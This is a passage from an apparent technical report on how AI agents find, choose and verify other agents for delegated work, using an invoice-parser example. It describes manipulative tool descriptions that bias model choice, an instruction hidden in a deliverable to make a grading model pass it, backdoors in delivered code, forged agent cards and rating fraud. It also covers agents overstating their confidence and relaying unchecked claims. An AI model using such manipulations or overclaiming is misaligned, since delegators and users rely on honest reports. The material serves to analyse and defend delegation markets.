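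The quality of this first search matters a great deal. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested its effect in a simulated market. Language-model agents representing customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the agents of competing businesses, and paid for an order. The researchers added up each customer's value minus the price paid, counting an order as worthless unless it included every item and amenity requested. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the search supplied the three best matches, but results were worse with an ordinary word-based search.

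Longer lists made the results even worse. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may handle long lists better, but a delegator has little reason to ask for 100 parser builders if five are enough.

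### How wording and order sway the choice

Once a model has a shortlist, the way advertisers have worded their entries can decide which one it picks. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*. They took 258 requests from a standard test of tool use, each with one tool that could handle it, and added a second tool that was identical except for its description. They ran every case with the two tools in both orders.

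Adding one sentence to a tool's description was enough to skew the model's choice. The sentence described the tool as "the most effective function for this purpose" and told the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78 percent of cases and the original in 11 percent, a ratio of more than seven to one. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reacted just as strongly. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one. Other phrases worked on only one of the two models. For example, mentioning a well-known company made GPT-4.1 use a tool more but barely affected Qwen2.5-7B.

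Part of that sentence was an instruction, which an honest firm might never write. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested ordinary sales language instead. Each trial gave a model one request and two listings, and Wang fixed the main hypotheses and analysis in advance. Some listings contained uncheckable praise, such as "world-class". Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. In three subject areas that Wang held back until the end, the gains were 35 and 31 points.

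Parser Builder's claim to be "highly accurate on all common layouts" is close to this kind of praise. The models did not favor claims that could be checked over superlatives. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised nano's picks by 28 points, while a single superlative raised them by 31.

Praise could also lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. This never happened in Wang's main tests when the tool lacked a required region or language, but it did happen when the tool's numeric limit was too small for the request. Nano picked such tools in 16 percent of trials without praise and 51 percent with it. In the worst case, the request involved a 300 MB file, and the tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. When the 5 MB tool was praised, nano chose it 80 percent of the time. Wang made this comparison after seeing the data, and mini made the same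 mistake less often, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. A delegator choosing an invoice parser has several such limits to compare, including the maximum file size and the number of invoices per job.

List order alone can affect which candidate an agent picks. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, given two identical tools, correctly used the first in 80 percent of cases and the second in 14 percent. In Wang's main study, the first of two identical listings was picked about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In Wang's earlier exploratory study, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second. Because the preferred position can differ between models, a registry can't correct for order by always putting the weaker candidate in the same place.

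Most of this evidence concerns tools, and neither experiment included today's strongest models. A delegator hiring an agent can also question it before deciding, which a model choosing a tool usually can't do. In Magentic Marketplace the agents did talk first, but all the models showed another bias in that they tended to accept the first proposal they received. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer.

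The delegator may not notice a bad choice afterwards, either. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from a web search, a code executor and another language-model agent. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the false results from each source, and 68 percent of those from web search. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes questioned a result or even gave the correct answer. A delegator whose model judges the finished parser just by reading it could make the same error, so it needs the test on its 200 held-back invoices.

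### What this means for an honest advertiser

Suppose 100 delegators each want an invoice parser, and only two equally good agents offer one. Each job earns the agent 40 dollars. With plain listings, each agent gets 50 jobs and makes 2,000 dollars. Wang estimates that adding praise to a listing multiplies the odds of being picked by about 10 for GPT-5.4-mini. If only one agent adds praise, its odds go from even to about 10 to 1. It then gets about 91 jobs and makes roughly 3,640 dollars, while the other gets about 9 jobs and makes roughly 360 dollars. The second agent can recover only by adding praise too, which returns both to 50 jobs.

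Wang describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by praising itself, whatever the other does, but when both do so, neither gains and delegators learn nothing. The calculation assumes that delegators choose agents the way Wang's models chose tools. If that is even roughly right, an honest agent that describes itself plainly will lose work to one that praises itself.

An honest agent can limit the damage from rivals' self-praise by advertising specific facts, such as the languages and layouts its parsers handle and the largest job it accepts, in the units customers use. Specific facts worked about as well as one superlative, and customers can hold the advertiser to them. But they worked less well than four kinds of praise combined, and a dishonest rival can invent facts of its own.

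Registries and delegators are in a better position to fix this. Wang recommends that registries show abilities and limits in separate fields, hide sales text from the model choosing a tool, and shuffle the list. When the competing tools had numeric limits, replacing prose and praise with fields raised nano's share of correct choices from 49 to 88 percent. Warning models in their instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one in five. Wang did not test whether registries could verify what advertisers put in the fields.

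A delegator can remove the adjectives from the descriptions on its shortlist without waiting for registries to change. It can then have its model choose twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the choice changes, the model doesn't reliably favor either agent, and the delegator can decide on price or ask both agents for more information.

### Registries or open bidding

Tomašev and colleagues argue that central registries will not scale, and prefer decentralized market hubs where delegators post tasks and agents bid for them. Their argument is convincing for a registry like UDDI's, where every provider had to submit entries and somebody had to keep them current. It is weaker against ARD, because publishers keep their own descriptions, any registry can crawl them, and nobody holds the master list. Search engines already index the web this way, and the web is far larger than any catalog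 of agents.

A better argument for bidding is that some information doesn't exist until there is a job. Parser Builder can say in a bid whether it has time this afternoon and what it would charge for these particular invoices, because it writes the bid after reading the task. A crawler can't collect that information in advance.

But every bid takes work to prepare. If the price stays at 100 dollars and every bidder is equally likely to win, a bidder's expected profit is 40 dollars divided by the number of bidders, before the cost of bidding. With 40 bidders that is one dollar, which doesn't pay for a careful look at the invoices. An open call also reveals what the delegator is working on to every potential bidder. And if the delegator's model favours the first proposal, agents will compete to answer quickly rather than well. The delegator can avoid that by setting a deadline, as Smith did,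 and showing its model all the bids together in random order.

A market hub doesn't remove the need for an index, either. If the call for bids goes to agents already known from their cards, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, something has to find those cards first. A hub that many agents use would have to decide which tasks each agent sees, and whoever runs it would have much the same influence as a registry operator. The journalist Branscombe remarks in *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026) that large software vendors have "an obvious interest" in defining how agent registries work. They would have the same interest in defining how hubs work.

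For most jobs, the two methods work better together. The delegator can search a registry for about five suitable agents and invite only those to bid. Each agent then has an expected profit of 8 dollars, enough to justify reading a few sample invoices before it bids.

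## How can a claim of ability be checked before the work is awarded?

The delegator has about five candidates for its invoice parser, and each has a card that its own operator wrote. A2A gives the delegator a sound way to check that a card is genuine but no way to check that its claims are true, so the delegator has to rely on outside credentials, benchmark scores, a trial task or the agent's past record to check the claims.

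### What a signed card proves

A client fetches a card before it has any reason to trust the server that provides it. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a forged card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. A delegator that used a forged Parser Builder card would send its invoices to the attacker's address.

An operator can guard against this by signing its card. Version 1.0 of A2A sets out the procedure:

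1. The operator leaves out the `signatures` field and rewrites the rest of the card as canonical JSON. Two programs may write the same card with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, which would give it two different hashes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme fixes the order and removes the spaces, so that equal cards always become identical text.
2. The operator writes a short header. It names the signing algorithm (`alg`) and the key (`kid`), and it may give a web address for a list of the operator's public keys (`jku`).
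3. The operator's software hashes the header and the canonical card together and signs the hash with the private key. The format is JSON Web Signature, a common standard for signing data on the web. The header and the signature then go into the card's `signatures` field.
4. The client puts the card it received into canonical form in the same way, looks up the public key, and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a single character of the address or of a skill, the check fails.

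The key lookup is the weak point, because a forger can sign a fake card with its own key and point the `jku` to its own key list, and the signature will be valid. The client therefore needs independent evidence that the key belongs to Parser Builder, such as finding it on Parser Builder's own domain. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for users of the AG2 agent software, advises clients to accept only algorithms from their own list. AG2's verifier also rejects unsigned cards, because otherwise a forger could avoid the check by deleting the signature.

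An encrypted web connection protects the card only on its way from the server. A signature stays with the card, so the delegator can also check a copy that it got from a registry or saved last month.

A valid signature on a claim of ability, like one on a test log, establishes only who made the claim and how it was worded. Parser Builder can sign the claim "highly accurate on all common layouts" whether or not its parsers work.

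### Credentials and benchmark scores

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares agent networks to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling, which lowers the average further. Similarly, an operator that spends money on making its agent reliable earns no more than one that spends nothing, as long as the two agents' cards look alike.

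One remedy is a credential, a signed statement about an agent that the agent can show to others. In AGNTCY's version, the Agent Badge, an issuer signs a copy of the agent's whole card. Anyone can verify the badge without having dealt with the agent before. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, this establishes where the card came from, and whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision. Nobody has to test the agent before the badge is issued, so the badge can include a claim copied from the card, such as "highly accurate", without any evidence for it.

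A credential for ability requires someone to run a test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that delegators look for agents that a reputable industry body has certified in a specific skill, such as translating legal documents. One careful test can serve many delegators, but they must trust the tester, and the agent's operator may be paying for the test. Mittal wants testers to publish signed transcripts that anyone can rerun, and perhaps to post a bond that they lose if a rerun exposes inflated results. Reruns would catch invented scores but, as Mittal concedes, not a subtle bias in the choice of tests, and some abilities are too expensive to test twice.

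An operator can also publish its own benchmark score. In Mittal's example, an agent states that it summarizes indemnification clauses with a reliability of about 0.91, and it gives the benchmark's name, size and date. It also warns that accuracy falls on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text), gives its model version, and sets the claim to expire after thirty days. The benchmark's size matters because a score of 91 percent on 100 items is consistent with a true rate from about 85 to 97 percent.

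Operators can game a public benchmark by tuning their agents on the answers, or by running the test ten times and reporting the best result. Keeping the questions secret prevents the tuning, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. A tester could prevent tuning and still allow most of this outside checking by publishing a hash of its questions in advance and releasing the questions once it stops using them. Even a fairly obtained score may not predict performance on the delegator's job. For example, an agent's score on clean American invoices is weak evidence of how it will handle creased German ones.

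### Trial tasks

The delegator can run its own test by giving a candidate a small job whose right answer the delegator already knows. For example, it could pay each candidate to write a parser for one supplier's invoices, then run each parser on a few invoices it has already read by hand.

To see what a trial is worth, suppose half the candidates deliver a working parser 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time. A random candidate then has a 50 percent chance of success, which is below the 56 percent the delegator needs before it should pay 100 dollars in advance. If a candidate passes one trial as hard as the real job, the chance that it is from the better half rises to 80 percent, and its chance of success on the job becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. Paying it in advance is now worth 0.68 × 180 − 100 = 22.40 dollars to the delegator on average. But only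 half of all candidates pass, so the delegator loses money if each trial costs more than 11.20 dollars, which is less than a fifth of the 60 dollars an agent spends on the full job.

A trial is worth even less if the delegator can test the finished parser before paying. A bad parser then costs the delegator only 4 dollars, so it may as well let the candidate attempt the real job, unless a failure would make it miss a deadline.

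Candidates can also cheat on a trial. One that stands to gain 100 dollars from an advance payment can pay a good agent 10 dollars to do the trial for it, or use its best model for the trial and a cheaper one for the job. Mittal's general condition is that faking an ability must cost more than it brings in, and a small trial before a large advance payment doesn't meet it. The delegator can disguise the trial as an ordinary job, but a clever candidate will take special care over every new customer's first order. An agent that passes honestly has shown only that it can do the work, and it may still not make the effort once it has been paid.

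### Past records and ERC-8004

A record of finished jobs covers more work than any trial and takes the delegator almost no effort to read. It also gives agents a reason to behave well, since a bad job may lose them future customers.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy jobs. Suppose Parser Builder has succeeded at all 190 of its jobs with clean printed invoices, but at only three of its ten jobs with handwritten ones. Its overall success rate is 96.5 percent, but a delegator with handwritten invoices should expect a rate closer to 30 percent. Tomašev and colleagues would replace the single score with separate credentials for each kind of work.

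An agent with a good record can also get away with more bluffing. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that can overstate its confidence to win work. The more a user trusts the agent, the more readily the user blames a failure on bad luck.

The best-known attempt at a shared record is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and has three registries:

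- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it and lists its services, such as an A2A address. The identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators. A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and it may link to a file with proof of payment.
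- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might rerun a job or check a cryptographic proof of it, then record whether the work passed.

The validation registry would help the delegator most, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working deployment of it on the three blockchains they studied, up to 13 May 2026. They collected every identity and reputation record from those chains:

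| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
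| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents are placeholders. A later revision of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes two patterns of mass registration. Some people use many wallets, probably in the hope of free tokens, while others register many agents from one wallet. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop only those who use one wallet.

The ratings are no more reliable. The registry sets no common scale, so a 4 might be out of 5 or out of 100. Averages are also cheap to move. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and a forger wants to raise that average to a target t. If 100 is the top rating, the number of top ratings the forger needs is

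k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which would cost less than 3 cents on Base. The registry doesn't enforce a maximum or minimum rating near these values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

ERC-8004's designers expected this. They advise users to count only reviewers they trust, and they left outside services to identify those reviewers. By May, such services had not met that need. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first funds from the same source. That doesn't prove they have the same owner, since a platform may fund wallets for many separate users. But the reviewers in the largest of these groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores and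 labels, which looks much more like automated reviewing than reviews from customers.

Xiong and colleagues recommend, among other things, requiring proof of payment with every rating and replacing the average with a median. Requiring payment would eliminate the simplest fake ratings, but it wouldn't stop an operator from hiring its own agent through a second wallet, since the money returns to the operator. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting the influence of reviewers who share a funder and making influence more expensive as the sums at stake grow.

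### Can an agent judge its own ability?

An honest operator might ask its agent how likely it is to succeed and pass the answer on to the delegator, but this is useful only if the agent can predict its own success.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The usual measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a model gave a higher estimate to a random task it solved than to a random task it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

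In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn about 50 cents per contract offered. As they saw their results, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more often and made more money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting and roughly broke even. All the models made sensible choices given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

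Several newer models are no better at predicting their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 hard programming tasks and asked them to predict whether they would succeed after reading the code but without running it. Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99 percent on average but solved 22 percent of the tasks. Asking several models did not help. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 made the same prediction in 87 percent of cases, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

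Some models overestimate their own ability much more than others. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that, on 100 command-line tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On one task from a harder set, both predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

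An agent card has no field for the model the agent runs on. If it did, a delegator could subtract that model's typical error from the agent's claim. A stated 90 percent would then mean roughly 77 percent from GLM-5.2, which is enough to justify paying in advance, and 52 percent from Qwen3.5-9B, which is not.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on open conjectures in geometry. The model picked the problems and kept only those it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that proved suitable, its average forecast was 62 percent, but it solved only nine, or 10 percent. Solving even nine open conjectures is impressive, and the gap between forecast and result is probably smaller for everyday work. The forecasts ranked the problems fairly well, with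 an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

Not all models are overconfident. In *AgentTime* (2026), models scored their own programming work after finishing it. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its work, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own, typically by more than 10 points. Training can also make an agent's estimates more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training raised the AUROC of an agent's first-step estimates from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

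*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the errors. When frontier models predicted their own behaviour, the predictions matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own. The predictions seem to reflect how AI assistants behave in general, and little that is specific to the model making them.

A delegator can still make some use of an agent's estimates. Parser Builder can probably identify which of ten invoice layouts will give it the most trouble, and the delegator could handle that one itself. But the delegator can't safely compare Parser Builder's estimate of 90 percent with a rival's estimate of 80 percent.

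An operator who lets an agent write its own listing could end up with a false one without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents rewrote the descriptions of real tools in each round, and buyer agents chose from the descriptions alone. The sellers' instructions were neutral, but competition was enough to make their descriptions misleading.

### Working with unreliable partners

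The delegator's model has to read the candidates' evidence and notice any problems. For example, it might ask Parser Builder for its accuracy on scanned invoices and get a figure for digital PDFs. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on this kind of mistake. In each of 1,000 tasks, a main agent had to collect facts from several other agents to reach a decision. The researchers then made one of those other agents unreliable.

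When the other agent answered about the wrong place, period or measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 98.7 to 45.8 percent, and in more than half of these tasks it never asked a corrective question. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell only from 96.7 to 90.7 percent. Most models coped well when the other agent ignored their first request, which is easier to notice than a plausible answer to a slightly different question. GPT-5.6 Sol still got 97.4 percent right in that case. When three agents failed in three different ways within one task, the six models with reported results scored between 6 and 45 percent.

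These results may overstate how well the models judge unfamiliar agents. The unreliable agents in the experiment were careless rather than dishonest, and they gave the right answer when the main agent asked properly. A candidate that wants to hide its poor results on scanned invoices won't give the right answer even then. Models also pass on claims they haven't checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

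When the researchers gave the main agent more specific instructions, telling it exactly what to ask again, four of six models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to answers about the wrong thing. A delegator can apply this by requiring candidates to report results in fixed fields, such as the type of invoice, the number tested and the date, and having an ordinary program compare those fields with the request.

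### Changes between advertisement and award

Even a true claim can go out of date before the delegator acts on it. If Parser Builder's operator replaces the model behind the agent without updating the card, the card's signature and any credentials and ratings stay valid. Mittal proposes that every change of model cancel the earlier evidence, and that all evidence expire after a set time even if the model hasn't changed. The first rule depends on the operator disclosing the change, and an operator that switches to a cheaper model has good reason not to. The delegator would then have to rely on the expiry date and occasional surprise trials.

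Under ERC-8004, ratings are attached to the agent's number, so anyone who buys the identity also gets its record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its address, its model or software version and the evidence of its past behaviour. A delegator could then see when the agent on offer was not the one that earned the record.

An agent can also lose a skill without any change to its model. If Parser Builder depends on an outside service to read text from scans, it can't do the job as advertised when that service goes down or doubles its price. Tomašev and colleagues list such outages among the reasons a delegator may need to change plans partway through, along with lost access to data and jumps in the cost of computing. Demand also affects speed, so an agent that returns a parser within an hour on a quiet day may take until the next day when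 a bigger customer's job is ahead in the queue.

Just before the award, the delegator can ask each finalist to state its current model, tools and waiting time in a signed message. The delegator can't look inside the agents to confirm the answers, but it would at least have a record of any false ones. The test on the 200 held-back invoices depends less on these answers, because it checks the delivered parser, whichever model and tools produced it.

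## What evidence can show that a delegated task was done?

Parser Builder has won the job and delivers a parser, a manual and a log of its own tests. The delegator has to decide whether to pay. It can test the parser, have a model or a person read the manual, or ask for technical evidence of how Parser Builder did the work. Checking costs anywhere from a fraction of a cent to tens of dollars, and the more expensive methods aren't always better at catching a bad parser.

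### The vocabulary of RFC 9334

RFC 9334 (Internet Engineering Task Force, 2023) defines terms for devices that must show an unfamiliar party what software they are running, and these terms also suit delegated work. An attester produces evidence, which is a set of claims about itself. A verifier judges the evidence against an appraisal policy and issues a result. A relying party uses the result to decide what to do.

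In the invoice example, Parser Builder is the attester, and the parser and test log are its evidence. A testing firm could be the verifier, with "at least 196 of the 200 invoices right" as its appraisal policy. The delegator is the relying party and may also act as its own verifier. The verifier and relying party roles are worth keeping separate because the relying party has its own policy under RFC 9334. Even if the testing firm correctly reports that the parser got 197 invoices right, the delegator may refuse to pay unless it has promised beforehand to accept that result.

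RFC 9334 also deals with replay, in which an attester presents old evidence as new. The verifier can prevent this by sending a random number that the attester must include in its signed evidence. Delegated work needs a similar link between the evidence and the product. If the test report includes the hash of the parser, Parser Builder can't have one parser tested and then deliver another.

### Testing the parser

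Suppose an invoice counts as right only if the supplier, date and amount all match the delegator's own reading, and the pass mark is 196 out of 200. A parser that gets each invoice wrong with probability e passes if it makes at most four errors:

P(pass) = Σ C(200, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(200 − k), summed over k = 0 to 4

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick the k invoices it gets wrong. The table compares this with two tests on 50 invoices.

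| True accuracy | Passes with 196 of 200 | Passes with 49 of 50 | Passes with 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 91% | 61% |
| 98% | 63% | 74% | 36% |
| 97% | 28% | 56% | 22% |
| 95% | 3% | 28% | 8% |

The large test separates a 99 percent accurate parser from a 95 percent accurate one quite well, though the outcome for a parser near the pass mark depends mostly on luck. The test still fails the 99 percent parser one time in 20, which lowers an honest delegatee's expected profit from 40 dollars to about 35.

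With 50 invoices, the delegator either accepts more than a quarter of the parsers that are 95 percent accurate or rejects more than a third of those that are 99 percent accurate. The larger test costs about 4 dollars instead of 1, but its better decisions are worth about 7.50 dollars per job if one delegatee in five delivers a 95 percent accurate parser and such a parser is worthless to the delegator.

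These figures assume that errors are independent, but a parser's errors often aren't. It may read one supplier's layout perfectly and fail on every invoice from another. Suppose a 95 percent parser fails completely on one layout in 20, and the 200 invoices come from only ten suppliers, each with its own layout. The parser passes whenever it can handle all ten layouts, which has a probability of 0.95^10, or 60 percent instead of 3 percent. The 200 invoices tell the delegator much more about the parser if they come from many suppliers.

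Errors in the answer key can also cause a good parser to fail. If the delegator has misread 1 percent of its own invoices, a parser that is 99 percent accurate will appear to be right on only about 98 percent, and its chance of passing falls from 95 to 63 percent. A delegatee that fails should therefore be able to see the disputed invoices. The delegator can't safely reuse those invoices, because Parser Builder could patch its parser to handle them. Even with fresh invoices, unlimited attempts would let a less accurate parser eventually pass by luck. If ten different parsers, each 95 percent accurate, are each tested on 200 new invoices, there is a 24 percent chance that at least one passes.

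Finally, a test can miss problems it wasn't designed to detect. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a delegatee may complete a task properly but hide a backdoor in the product. A parser that reads 199 invoices correctly and secretly sends copies to a competitor would pass the test. The delegator can catch some of this by running the test on a machine without network access and checking whether the parser tries to connect.

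### Grading the manual

No program can count the clear sentences in a manual, but the delegator can give the manual to a language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria, and have the model score the manual on each criterion. This usually costs a few cents.

On some tasks, model graders agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a grader marked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against yes-or-no criteria. It agreed with one human reviewer 89.5 percent of the time and with another 87 percent, while the two reviewers agreed with each other 94.5 percent of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which covers undesirable behaviour by chatbots, the grader agreed with people 86.7 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time.

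Model graders do much worse on other tasks. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 gave an average correctness score of 1.44 out of 2, while human raters gave 1.24. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.14. The grader in *BLUEX v2* was also too generous, and its most common error was to pass an answer that people failed, which favours the delegatee.

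*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews other known biases. Graders that compare two texts are influenced by the order in which the texts appear, and graders tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. A grader can also be highly consistent and still disagree with people, so getting the same score from five gradings of the manual is weak evidence. A dishonest delegatee could exploit a grader more directly by hiding an instruction in the manual that tells the grader to pass it. Tomašev and colleagues include this attack in their list of threats.

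Using several graders helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases in which a specialised grading model had confidently disagreed with the human label. The language models made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, where about 121 would be expected. Some of these errors may lie in the human labels, since the written criterion could clearly support an answer that the rater didn't give, but either way a second model's opinion is not fully independent. Making the criteria easier to check seems to help more than adding graders. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models agreed with three people 88 percent as much as the people agreed with each other on a checkable measure of task quality, but only 58 and 66 percent as much on two subjective measures.

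If the acceptance rule is too strict, an honest delegatee may have reason to decline a job even when the grader is fairly good. Suppose the manual must pass five criteria, such as whether it explains installation, and the grader judges each correctly 88 percent of the time, independently. A manual that meets all five criteria then gets five passes only 53 percent of the time. An honest delegatee with a 99 percent parser would have a 50 percent chance of passing both the invoice test and the manual check. It needs a 60 percent chance to cover its costs, so it should decline the job.

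If the rule requires only four passes out of five, that chance rises to 84 percent and the delegatee can expect a profit of 24 dollars. But a manual that fails two of the criteria is then accepted about 16 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Real graders tend to pass work, which would make the deal safer for the delegatee and riskier for the delegator than calculated here.

A human audit is the obvious alternative, especially since the delegator asked for documentation that a person can read. A good technical writer can notice that the manual omits scanned invoices, even if the rubric doesn't ask about them. But at 60 dollars an hour, a half-hour audit would cost 30 of the 76 dollars the delegator expects to gain. People are also inconsistent, as the agreement rates above show, and Tomašev and colleagues note that overseers with too many requests start approving them without much thought.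 A delegator with many small jobs would do better to pay for careful audits of a few of them, or of disputed cases only.

### Signed logs

Parser Builder could also supply a record of its work. In their proposal for networks of personal agents, Wang and colleagues want each agent to return a signed package of evidence with its result. The package includes timestamps and an ordered list of the tools the agent called, with a hash of each entry so that the agent can withhold private details. If each entry also includes the hash of the one before it, nobody can change an early entry without changing all the later ones.

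Such a log takes almost no work to produce, and it is useful in a dispute because Parser Builder can't easily deny what it has signed. But Parser Builder writes the log itself, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

The delegator should therefore look for entries signed by someone else. If Parser Builder reports using an outside text-recognition service, that service could sign a receipt for the call. To fake the entry, Parser Builder would need the service's help or signing key.

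### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor. It runs a program in encrypted memory, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. When the program loads, the chip hashes the code. It then uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign a statement containing this hash and a random number supplied by the verifier. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expected.

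In the invoice example, a TEE could act as a neutral tester. Both sides first inspect a short test program and agree on its hash. Parser Builder then loads its encrypted parser, and the delegator loads the 200 encrypted invoices. The chip runs the test and signs the score. The delegator gets a score it can trust before it has a copy of the parser, and Parser Builder never sees the invoices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the delegator could also confirm that the right agent code is running in a TEE before sending any sensitive data.

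Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that TEEs are fast, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and how it built the protected environment. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that taps the memory traffic of recent Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. An attacker with these keys could forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a delegator shouldn't rely on a TEE in the delegatee's own office. A TEE at a large cloud provider is safer if the delegator trusts the provider.

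### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a given program produced a given output, without revealing the program's private inputs. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The prover writes the computation as a very large set of equations over the integers modulo a prime, and commits to every intermediate value with a cryptographic fingerprint so that it can't change the values later.

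The verifier can check the computation without repeating it because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If a prover substitutes a false polynomial for the true one, a random point from a set of N values exposes it with probability at least 1 − d/N. The sumcheck protocol, which most provers for large language models use, repeats this check in rounds. A sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a small polynomial. The prover can also derive the random numbers from hashes of its own earlier messages, which turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check.

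Generating the proof is slow but has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that the zkLLM system would need about 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens of output from a model with 13 billion parameters. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, while newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Proofs remain slow on ordinary processors, even for tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens through the smallest GPT-2 model.

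| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 test | GPT-2 Small | 32 CPU threads | 6.5 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 0.39 s | Xia and colleagues |
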